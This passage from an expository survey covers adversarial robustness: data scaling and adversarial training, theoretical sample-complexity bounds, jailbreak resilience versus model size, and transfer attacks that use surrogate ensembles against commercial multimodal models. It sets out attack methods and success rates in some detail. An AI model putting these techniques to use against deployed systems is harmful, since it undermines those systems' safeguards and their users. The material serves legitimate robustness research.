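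Missing examples do not seem to be the whole problem, because adding them did not solve it. KataGo's developers put ring positions into its training, but Wang and colleagues report that the weakness persisted in versions trained to resist the attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, training a new attacker against each defended program. The new attacker won 91 percent of games against a KataGo trained on hand-made ring positions, and 81 percent against one that had gone through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The attacker won 78 percent of those games, so the convolutional network's local processing cannot be the only cause. Some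 of the defended programs stopped the attacks they had trained on, but most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring.

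## How more training data changes a model's resistance to altered inputs

KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training data, but new attackers still won most of their games against it. Adding training data has worked better for image classifiers. Researchers have measured how much resistance extra images provide, and in one simple case they have proved how many examples a resistant model needs.

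### Robust accuracy and adversarial training

Ordinary accuracy is the probability that a model $f$ gives the correct label $y$ to a new input $x$. Robust accuracy also requires the correct label on every version of $x$ within the perturbation budget:

$$\Pr\big[f(x')=y\ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon \text{ in each feature } i\big].$$

The two figures can differ greatly, as they did for the linear classifier with 10,000 features, because harmful changes are a tiny share of possible changes and ordinary examples almost never contain one.

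Adversarial training puts the harmful changes into the training data. For each batch of examples, the training program attacks the current model, usually with a few steps of projected gradient descent. It keeps the correct labels on the altered inputs and adjusts the parameters $w$ to lower the loss on them:

$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L_w(x+\delta,\,y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training has to rerun the attack whenever the model's parameters change. With the usual ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied the method to ImageNet, a benchmark of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes,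 but their models gained resistance only to one-step attacks. Madry and colleagues then showed that training against multi-step attacks gives resistance to those too.

A network that resists attacks on its training pictures may not resist attacks on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified nearly all of its training pictures correctly, but only 47 percent of new ones. Without an attack, it classified 87 percent of new pictures correctly. The network evidently had enough capacity to resist attacks on the pictures it had seen, which suggests that 50,000 training pictures were too few for that resistance to extend to new ones.

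### One example can be enough for ordinary accuracy

Schmidt and colleagues studied the shortage of training data in a setting simple enough for proofs. Examples have $d$ features and belong to one of two classes, $y=1$ with average $\theta$ and $y=-1$ with average $-\theta$. Each example is its class average plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each feature. The vector $\theta$ has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The learner has to estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples.

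Suppose $d$ is 3,072, the number of brightness values in a 32-by-32 colour picture, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. A learner with a single example $(x,y)$ can use $\hat w = yx$ as the weights of a linear classifier. About 42 percent of these weights have the wrong sign, but the classifier is still right about 98 percent of the time. The useful contributions to a new example's score add up to $d = 3{,}072$, while the noise contributions mostly cancel and come to about $\sigma^2\sqrt d \approx 1{,}400$. If σ grows like $d^{1/4}$, both quantities grow in proportion to $d$, so one example remains enough however many features there are.

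An attacker who moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_i|\hat w_i|$. Because this sum uses absolute values, the noise in the weights no longer cancels. The average absolute weight here is 4.07, so with ε at 0.25 the score falls by about 3,125. That is slightly more than the useful part of the score, 3,072, and robust accuracy is about 49 percent.

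More examples help because averaging $n$ of them divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt n$. With four examples, the average weight shrinks to 2.15 and robust accuracy rises to about 97 percent. A classifier that used θ itself as its weights would almost never fail under this attack. The learner is therefore vulnerable because it has too little data, which is not why the classifier with 10,000 weak features is vulnerable.

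The shortage of training data gets worse in higher dimensions. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 brightness values, 49 times as many as a 32-by-32 one. If σ rises to 13.2, in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, one training example still gives an ordinary accuracy of about 98 percent, but robust accuracy falls below 0.1 percent. Raising robust accuracy back to nearly half takes seven examples, which matches the square root of the 49-fold increase in brightness values.

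### The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues

A cleverer learner than one that averages might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove a limit for all of them:

> Let $g_n$ be any learning algorithm, meaning any function from $n$ examples to a two-class classifier $f_n$. Let $\sigma=c_1 d^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon\ge 0$. Draw θ from the standard Gaussian distribution $N(0,I)$ in $d$ dimensions, then draw $n$ examples from the model with that θ and σ. If
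> $$n\le c_2\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d},$$
> then the expected robust error of $f_n$ is at least $\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1d\right)$.

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants independent of $d$. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a robust error of one half, so training on fewer than this number of examples does essentially no better against an attacker.

A companion theorem shows that averaging comes close to the limit. Suppose θ has length $\sqrt d$ and σ is at most a constant times $d^{1/4}$. For budgets $\varepsilon$ between $\tfrac14 d^{-1/4}$ and $\tfrac14$, the averaging classifier with high probability has a robust error of at most 1 percent once $n$ reaches a constant times $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. For smaller budgets, one example is enough.

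The proof of the lower bound depends on how well θ can be estimated from $n$ examples. The best estimate of θ has entries of typical size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such entries is bigger by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. If the largest entry is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from every example of one class and add it to every example of the other. The learner then cannot tell the two classes apart using what it knows. Solving this condition for $n$, with σ² proportional to $\sqrt d$, gives the bound. The attacker computes the change from the training examples alone, without the learning algorithm or the trained parameters, and the same change works against every learner.

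The theorem describes how the number of training examples needed grows with dimension, for data much simpler than photographs. It does not imply that CIFAR-10 classifiers need 55 times as many pictures (55 is roughly the square root of 3,072), because the bound also multiplies $\sqrt d$ by the square of the budget. When ε is 0.25, $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ is only 3.5. Dividing by the logarithm reduces it further, so the lower bound is too small to rule anything out for the 3,072-feature example above.

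The number of training examples needed to resist an attack also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second model of the data, in which every feature is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many examples. But a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example then gives a robust error of at most 1 percent. In experiments, a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

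### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Labelling more pictures is slow and largely unnecessary. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved that the extra examples need no labels in the Gaussian model. A learner with enough labelled examples for ordinary accuracy can guess the labels of the rest. The guesses are right more often than wrong, so the average computed from them still points towards θ, and its noise shrinks as examples are added.

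The researchers then added 500,000 unlabelled pictures to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, labelled them with an ordinary classifier and trained a second network adversarially on the combined set. Its robust accuracy was 62.5 percent, compared with 55.4 percent for a leading earlier method that did not use the extra pictures. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9 to 89.7 percent. On a set of photographed house numbers, adding 531,000 pictures raised robust accuracy from 75.3 to 86.0 percent, and using their true labels instead of guessed ones added only 0.4 points more.

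Carmon and colleagues found signs of diminishing returns, since the first 100,000 unlabelled pictures provided roughly half the gain. Later groups went much further by training on pictures made by image generators. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, for changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 256. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses the same test, lists Carmon and colleagues' network at 59.53 percent, below the figure they first reported.

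| Network | Training pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 550,000 | 59.53% |
| A record from 2023, which another group soon raised to 71.07% | up to 50 million generated | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 500 million, mostly generated | 73.71% |
| The same network with a filter added after training | no new pictures | 75.28% |

Even if more data had caused the entire rise from 59.53 to 73.71 percent, each doubling of the data would have added only about 1.4 points, and the networks and training settings improved too. The last gain required no additional images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added a step that replaces small variations in the network's internal signals with the average, because attacks use those variations more than ordinary classification does.

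That score was still the highest among the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 entries for this budget when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared them with conventional models. The entries' average robust accuracy was 53.4 percent. Resistance also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The top network classifies 93.6 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best conventional model.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion pictures. On ImageNet, it reached a robust accuracy of 71.0 percent for changes of up to 4 brightness levels, 11.4 points above the previous record. They enlarged the network and the dataset together, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the data alone. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports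 further gains when a classifier also learns to match the internal representations of an image generator, although leading defences still rely on adversarial training.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far this approach can go. They trained networks with different numbers of parameters $N$ on different numbers of generated pictures $D$, and fitted the loss under attack to

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'.$$

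Increasing $N$ and $D$ shrinks the first two terms but not $E'$. Both $E'$ and $B'$ depend on how realistic the generated pictures are. Even with perfectly realistic pictures, the fitted curve levels off at about 90 percent robust accuracy. Reaching that level by scale alone would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors current in 2024.

Part of the remaining 10 percent may come from flaws in the benchmark. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test pictures that their best network got wrong. Assuming people would classify all the other test pictures correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5 percent. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Without those, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5 percent instead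 of 73.7. Three team members are a small sample, but their results suggest that 100 percent is the wrong target at this attack budget.

### When more examples widen the gap

Adversarially trained models can be less accurate than conventional ones on unaltered inputs, and more training data can also widen this gap. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved that this can happen in Gaussian and binary models like those of Schmidt and colleagues.

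The 10,000 weak features from the linear classifier show how it can happen. Each averages 0.02 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of 1, and the attacker can move it by 0.05. A simple adversarial learner keeps a feature only if its measured average exceeds 0.05 in size, and gives every feature it keeps the same weight, positive or negative. A conventional learner uses each measured average as a weight. Their ordinary accuracies are:

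| Training examples | Conventional learner | Adversarial learner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 77% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 53% |

With few training examples, the adversarial learner's estimates of the features are noisy, so it keeps many weak features that appear strong enough. Most of these point toward the correct label, so they help on ordinary inputs. With 10,000 examples, the estimates are accurate, and the learner drops almost all of the weak features because they would not survive an attack.

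The effect of more training data depends on how much the attacker can alter each input. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) shows that when a model is trained to resist a weak attacker, more data improves its accuracy on unaltered inputs. With a strong attacker, more data reduces that accuracy, and with a medium one, accuracy can rise, fall and rise again. These results are for simple models, but in Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, extra images improved accuracy on both unaltered and altered inputs.

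### Fitting the data smoothly takes a large model

A larger dataset may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with $p$ parameters that fits $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions. They measure its smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. A small constant guarantees that small changes to an input have small effects. Write $\nu^2$ for the amount of unpredictable variation in the labels, and suppose that the model's mean squared training error is lower than $\nu^2$ by at least γ. Then, with high probability,

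$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

where the sign $\gtrsim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Keeping the Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about $nd$ parameters, although about $n$ are enough to fit the examples in some way. For 50,000 pictures with 3,072 values each, $nd$ is about 150 million.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the model's output only slightly, and no parameter is astronomically large. Standard networks with bounded weights satisfy this.
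- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of sources that do. This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. The chance that a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its average by $t$ or more is at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, for some constant $c$.
- The labels contain noise, so $\nu^2$ is above zero, and the model fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow. In effect, it has memorised some accidents.

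Under these assumptions, a smooth function is nearly constant on high-dimensional data, so any one such function has a chance of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ of matching $n$ noisy labels. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$.

Bubeck and Sellke themselves say it is uncertain how well their theorem describes real pictures. Photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, so the relevant $d$ may be much smaller than 3,072. The theorem also uses straight-line distance, whereas the benchmarks limit the change to each pixel. Later work, beginning with *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), has relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants, including a factor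 of 1/512 in front of the bound, so 150 million is a rule of thumb based on how the bound grows, not a minimum for CIFAR-10.

Experiments support a weaker version of the rule. Bubeck and Sellke point to tests by Madry and colleagues on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10 to 90 percent as networks reached roughly 200,000 parameters. But size alone is not enough. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.6 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the previous record holder, which had 267 million. Both networks used the same amount of computation, but the smaller one trained on more pictures.

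Under the formula, adding examples to a model of fixed size makes it less smooth only if the model fits the noise in the larger dataset. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping the training earlier can avoid this, and that experiments have confirmed the benefit.

### Model size in language models

The evidence for language models is mixed and concerns model size more than training data. Larger models are less affected by superficial changes. *FLUKE* (2025) tested three Llama models on altered mathematics problems and measured their fragility, where lower is better. With spelling changes, the model with 8 billion parameters scored 10 percent, and those with 70 and 405 billion both scored 2 percent. With changes involving negation, the three models scored 22, 17 and 18 percent, in order of size.

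Resistance to deliberate attacks on a model's safety training shows no consistent trend with model size. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that larger ones tended to resist better, but with so few models the trend could be chance (p = 0.12). Attacks on a model with 7 billion parameters succeeded 62 percent of the time, twice as often as attacks on a model with 3 billion from another developer. In a family of open models covered by *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025), the success rate of a gradient-based attack rose with size, from 33 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 55 percent at 32 billion. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three models that score the quality of text and found that the middle-sized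 one was generally the most resistant.

Larger models can still take more computation to attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured this computation for models from one family. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied it by 19.8 for a gradient-based attack and by 2.7 for a simpler attack. Much of the larger increase probably comes from the computation needed to run a model 14 times as big, rather than from greater resistance at each step. Differences in safety training are a plausible reason why models of similar size vary so much.

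### When a larger dataset makes evasion harder

The training method matters more than the amount of data. Carmon and colleagues also trained a network conventionally on their 550,000 pictures. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.4 percent and its robust accuracy was zero. The additional data improved the network's ordinary accuracy but not its resistance to altered inputs, because conventional training rewards only the former. A larger dataset therefore does little to protect a conventionally trained image classifier from a white-box attacker.

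With adversarial training, more data reliably helps on the image benchmarks, but only against changes that the training covers. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) found that networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel did poorly against other kinds of alteration. Scale has since narrowed this gap but not closed it. The billion-parameter ImageNet network, trained only against per-pixel limits, beat similarly trained predecessors by 13 to 14 points on two other kinds of limit. Attacks are hardest to cover in training when the attacker can choose their form, as KataGo's attackers could.

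*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2 percent on average, while a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4 percent. Some models trained on carefully selected data resisted the attacks better than others trained on far more. The attacks were mostly masks, corruptions and changes of style, and did not search for the worst change to each image, so the results are better evidence of general robustness than of resistance to a determined white-box attacker.

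The amount of training data a model needs to resist altered inputs depends on the input dimension. Higher resolution gives an attacker more places to make small changes, and in the Gaussian model the number of examples has to grow with the square root of the dimension to compensate. Structure in real pictures can reduce this requirement, as the black and white pixels of MNIST do, but nobody has found an equally simple shortcut for photographs. Even after training on hundreds of millions of pictures, the best CIFAR-10 network loses 18 points of accuracy when an attacker knows its parameters and can change each pixel by up to 3 percent of its range.

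## Attacking a hidden model by way of a similar one

An attacker who doesn't have a model's parameters cannot compute its gradient, but can compute the gradient of another model that does the same job. Adversarial examples built on the second model often fool the first too. Researchers call this transfer, and it lets an attacker use white-box methods against a model that a company keeps private.

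### From surrogate to target

In the usual method, as Katzir and Elovici (2021) describe it in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, the attacker trains a surrogate model on public data, runs a white-box attack on it, and gives the resulting adversarial examples to the target. The first two steps happen on the attacker's computer, so the target's owner can't notice them. Recent studies mostly download a surrogate instead of training one. In the earlier studies that Katzir and Elovici reviewed, roughly 30 to 70 percent of the examples also fooled the target.

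Write $f_S$ for the surrogate, $f_T$ for the target, $x$ for the original input and $x'$ for the altered one. The example transfers if

$$f_S(x')\neq f_S(x)\quad\text{and}\quad f_T(x')\neq f_T(x).$$

A targeted attack also requires both models to give the same wrong answer, $f_T(x')=f_S(x')$, which is much harder to achieve. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) cites a large 2017 test in which transferable untargeted examples were easy to find, but targeted ones rarely produced the intended answer on another model.

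### With 60 percent of the signs right

The linear classifier with 10,000 features shows how good a surrogate has to be. Its weights are all 0.01 or −0.01, the budget is 0.05 per feature, and an attacker who knows every sign can move the score by 5. Suppose instead that the attacker has a surrogate with the right sign for a share $p$ of the weights. Each correct sign moves the score by 0.0005 in the attacker's direction, and each wrong one moves it back by the same amount. The total shift is

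$$\big[p-(1-p)\big]\times 10{,}000\times 0.0005=(2p-1)\times 5.$$

When the attacker gets 60% of the signs right ($p=0.6$), 6,000 features contribute 3.0 and the other 4,000 subtract 2.0, for a net change of 1.0 in the score. This is twenty times the 0.05 change that guessing every sign at random typically produces.

A surrogate of this quality takes little data. Each feature averages 0.02 in one class and −0.02 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who averages $n$ labelled examples gets any given sign right with probability $\Phi(0.02\sqrt n)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the surrogate uses only these signs, with weights of equal size, the results are:

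| Attacker's own examples | Signs right | Surrogate's ordinary accuracy | Shift in target's score | Target's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 60% | 66% | 1.0 | 84% |
| 700 | 70% | 79% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 1,800 | 80% | 88% | 3.0 | 16% |
| 4,100 | 90% | 95% | 4.0 | 2% |
| Has the target's weights | 100% | 97.7% | 5.0 | 0.1% |

The surrogate trained on 700 examples is a mediocre classifier, but attacks built with it reduce the target's accuracy from 97.7 percent to about 50 percent.

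The shift is also proportional to the budget, so an attacker can make up for a poor surrogate with a larger change. At $p=0.6$, a budget of 0.25 moves the score by 5, as much as a budget of 0.05 does with full knowledge. Kurakin and colleagues found the same tendency in image networks, where raising the budget meant that a larger share of the examples that fooled one network also fooled a second of the same design.

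Several assumptions in this example favour the attacker. Both models use the same features, and all the weights are equally large, so it makes no difference which 4,000 signs are wrong. If a few weights were much larger than the rest and the surrogate had the wrong signs for those, getting 60 percent of the signs right might achieve nothing. The signs also stay the same however far the input moves, which is not true of a neural network. And $p$ has to exceed one half, which requires the two models to have something in common.

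### Why separately trained models make the same errors

Much of what the models have in common comes from the data. In the linear example, a feature that averages 0.02 in class A pushes any learner towards a weight of the same sign. The 2020 survey gives this explanation for real networks, citing work by Ilyas and colleagues on non-robust features. If fragile but predictive patterns are a property of the dataset, models with very different designs will come to depend on them.

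Other errors are specific to one model and do not transfer, such as the uneven weights in the example with 5,000 pairs of equal features. An attacker who knows these weights can move the score by 50, but one whose surrogate has even weights will raise or lower both features in every pair together, which moves the score by only 5. The surrogate contains no information about the random initial values that made the target's weights uneven.

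In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for this surrogate-specific part in networks that match pictures with text. Using a CLIP network as the surrogate, they ran the same attack on a real photograph, random noise, and the average of all the pictures in a dataset, then added each resulting change to the real photograph. All three changes fooled the surrogate. The changes built on noise or the average picture lost much more of their effect than the one built on the photograph when tested on two networks of different design, but they held up better on another CLIP network. The attack evidently exploits some peculiarities of the surrogate's family that have little to do with what a picture shows. Yu and colleagues improved transfer by estimating the contribution of these peculiarities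 to the gradient and removing it.

Models can also differ in which parts of a picture they use. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about pictures, with a CLIP image encoder, the part of a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers. The study divided each picture into patches and selected the fifth that mattered most to each model. The patches common to both sets made up 0.11 of all the patches in either, which is what two randomly chosen fifths would give. An attack that concentrates on the regions important to the surrogate can therefore leave most of the regions important to the target untouched. Using a caption to select the regions that the text describes doubled the overlap to 0.22.

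### Three factors in transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula that separates the target's contribution from the surrogate's. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's. If the budget limits the straight-line length of the change to ε, the best attack on the surrogate is a step of length ε along $\hat g$. To a first approximation, this raises the target's loss by

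$$\Delta L=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g\cdot g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would get $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a white-box attack's effect that survives the transfer. In the linear example it equals $2p-1$, so a surrogate with 60 percent of the signs right has a cosine of 0.2.

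The length of $g$ depends only on the target. A target whose loss rises steeply when the input changes is easier to attack, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues compared models trained with the same algorithm and found that a stronger penalty on large weights produced smaller gradients and better resistance to attack.

The third factor is the surrogate's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. A complex surrogate tends to have an irregular loss with many small peaks, and the attack may stop at a peak that no other model has. A simpler surrogate has a smoother loss, and its peaks are more likely to reflect the data. Attacks on it need larger changes to the input, but they work on more models.

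The researchers tested these predictions on classifiers that distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a different 5,900. The attacker knew that the inputs were pixels but did not know the target's training data, learning algorithm or parameters, and could not query the target. Attacks built on simple surrogates transferred better on average, and the cosine predicted how close an attack came to white-box results. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

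Transfer also works on models that have no gradient. A random forest classifies by a vote among many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input. Small changes computed on other models made random forests misclassify digits. One tree tested whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. In a second experiment, on Android malware, the attacker could add at most 30 features to a program, and the forests were much harder to fool because so few changes seldom affect every tree.

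The advice to choose a simple surrogate has not held up everywhere. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image-recognition services and found that a surrogate of moderate depth could beat both simpler and deeper ones. No single architecture was the best surrogate for all the services. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their own resistance to attack, and this ranking did not reliably predict which ones made good surrogates. The cosine is a better guide, but computing it takes the target's gradient, which is exactly what the attacker lacks. (An attacker who can send queries may be able to improve the alignment by training the surrogate on the target's answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) found that the gradients of such copies correlate with the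 target's.)

### Several surrogates, or a very small one

An attacker who cannot tell which surrogate is best aligned with the target can attack several at once. Suppose five surrogates each have the right sign for 60 percent of the weights and make their errors independently. Taking the majority sign for each weight is then right for 68 percent of them, and the shift rises from 1.0 to 1.8. If all five had the same signs wrong, the majority would be no more accurate than a single surrogate, so the surrogates need to resemble the target but make different errors from one another.

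Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, measured the benefit in a simulated shop. A model looks at a screenshot with two products and has to click on the cheaper one. The attacker alters the photograph of the expensive product by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and succeeds if the model clicks on that product. These were the results for GPT-4o:

| Surrogates | Success rate |
|---|---|
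| Qwen-VL | 13% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 16% |
| Both | 41% |
| Both, plus MiniGPT-4 | 43% |
| All three, plus InternVL | 45% |

With an unaltered photograph, GPT-4o clicked on the expensive product 2 percent of the time. Adding a second surrogate more than doubled the attack's success rate, and adding two more helped little. A visible "Best Deal" label succeeded 19 percent of the time, more often than the hidden attack did with a single surrogate. The test was also easy for the attacker, who knew the screen layout and only needed the model to make one click, not complete a purchase.

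When no suitable model is available to download, the attacker may need only a few pictures to train one. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li and Guo (2020) studied a "no-box" attacker, who knows nothing of the target or its training data and cannot query it, but can collect tens of pictures of the same kind. A classifier trained on so few pictures would mostly memorise them, so they trained networks to produce pictures instead. The most effective version learned to turn each picture into a typical example of its class. Adversarial examples built on these networks reduced the average accuracy of a commercial celebrity recogniser to 15.4 percent, and an attack built on a full face-recognition network, trained in the ordinary way, did about as well. However, any wrong name counted as a success, which is easier to achieve than making the recogniser give a particular wrong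 name.

### Tests on commercial models in 2026

Current commercial multimodal large language models (MLLMs) take pictures along with text and answer in sentences. Their makers don't publish the parameters and reveal little about the design. In May 2026, Wang, Ma and colleagues tested attacks on six of these models in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*. In each attack, the attacker altered one photograph to try to make the model describe it as if it were a second photograph.

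The researchers used 1,000 pairs and allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels per pixel, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. A careful viewer might notice changes of that size. The altered pictures averaged 0.73 on a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical.

The surrogates were five open image encoders, three of them versions of CLIP. Write $z_n(x)$ for the list of numbers that encoder $n$ computes from picture $x$. The attack alters the first photograph until its lists resemble those of the second photograph, $t$, by minimizing

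$$1-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(z_n(x'),\,z_n(t)\big).$$

Wang and colleagues added two main refinements to this established approach. First, their method also matches the output of some earlier layers in each encoder, choosing layers whose gradients point in a similar direction to the whole ensemble's gradient. Second, it starts with a coarse version of the second photograph and adds the details later. The choice of layers mattered most. In a smaller test with 100 pairs, leaving out the earlier layers reduced the success rate on GPT-5.4 from 69 to 36 percent.

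A free-text description is seldom simply right or wrong, so the researchers judged success by similarity. The commercial model described the altered photograph and the second photograph in one sentence each, and another language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The main results count any score above 0.5 as a success. Under the scoring instructions, scores of 0.5 to 0.7 are for descriptions of the same subject that differ in perspective or leave out details, and scores of 0.8 to 0.9 are for closely related descriptions of the same subject.

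The table compares the new method with M-Attack-v2, which *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* introduced in February 2026.

| Target | New method, above 0.5 | New method, above 0.8 | M-Attack-v2, above 0.5 | M-Attack-v2, above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 54.3% | 83.9% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8% | 17.7% | 36.9% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.3% | 29.9% | 63.0% | 14.7% |
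| Gemini 3.1 | 70.2% | 25.5% | 43.8% | 11.1% |
| Claude 4.6 | 69.2% | 25.0% | 64.5% | 21.5% |
| Claude 4.7 | 76.5% | 30.7% | 70.2% | 23.5% |

The threshold affects these figures more than the method does. M-Attack-v2's success rate fell from 39.5 percent on GPT-4o to 5.5 percent on GPT-5.4 by the stricter standard, and from 83.9 to 36.9 percent by the looser one. The looser standard still rules out some attacks, since one older method never met it on any of the six models. But *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), which uses a similar score, found that descriptions close to the attacker's goal can still contain details of the original picture. A score just above 0.5 is best read as a sign that the attacker changed the apparent subject but did not fully control what the model reports.

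Both methods did worse on the later GPT and Gemini models than on the earlier ones, but better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6. Part of the new method's lead may also come from its surrogates, because M-Attack-v2 used only CLIP encoders. When Wang and colleagues gave M-Attack-v2 the two additional encoders and tested it on six open models, its success rate rose by 1 to 11 points but stayed below the new method's. The largest gain was on InternVL3-78B, a larger model from the same family as one of the added surrogates.

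Attacks have kept working on later models. In October, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reported an average success rate of 66.7 percent across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 21.5 points above the best earlier method. A revised version of the M-Attack-v2 paper reports results on even newer models. With a mixed set of surrogates, the attack succeeded at least 98 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded less often on the GPT-6 models, where the two surrogates from outside the CLIP family raised the success rate by 7 to 14 points.

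The large budget helps the attacker in all these tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) argues that the common laboratory test, which allows changes of up to 16 brightness levels and accepts any wrong answer, can overstate how well an attack transfers. The commercial tests avoid the problem of accepting any wrong answer, since the attacker needs a particular description.

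Transfer was much weaker in a study with a tighter limit on changes to the image and a yes-or-no outcome. Qian (2026), in *JECA²*, attacked models that judge whether a photograph is a forgery, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels. Altering only the picture fooled an open forensic model 80.3 percent of the time when the attacker had its parameters. On three older commercial models, the attack succeeded 11.9 percent of the time for Claude 3 Opus, 14.6 percent for GPT-4V and 18.2 percent for Gemini Pro, compared with 2.7 percent for random noise. An attempt counted as a success only if the model had recognised the original forgery and then called the altered version real. Qian describes the transfer to closed services as limited.

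Published success rates for transfer attacks on OpenAI's models of that generation include 92.5 percent for changing a description, 41 percent for causing a wrong click and 14.6 percent for reversing a verdict. The attacks also had different budgets and surrogates, so none of these figures is a general success rate for transfer attacks.

### The attacker cannot tell which example will work

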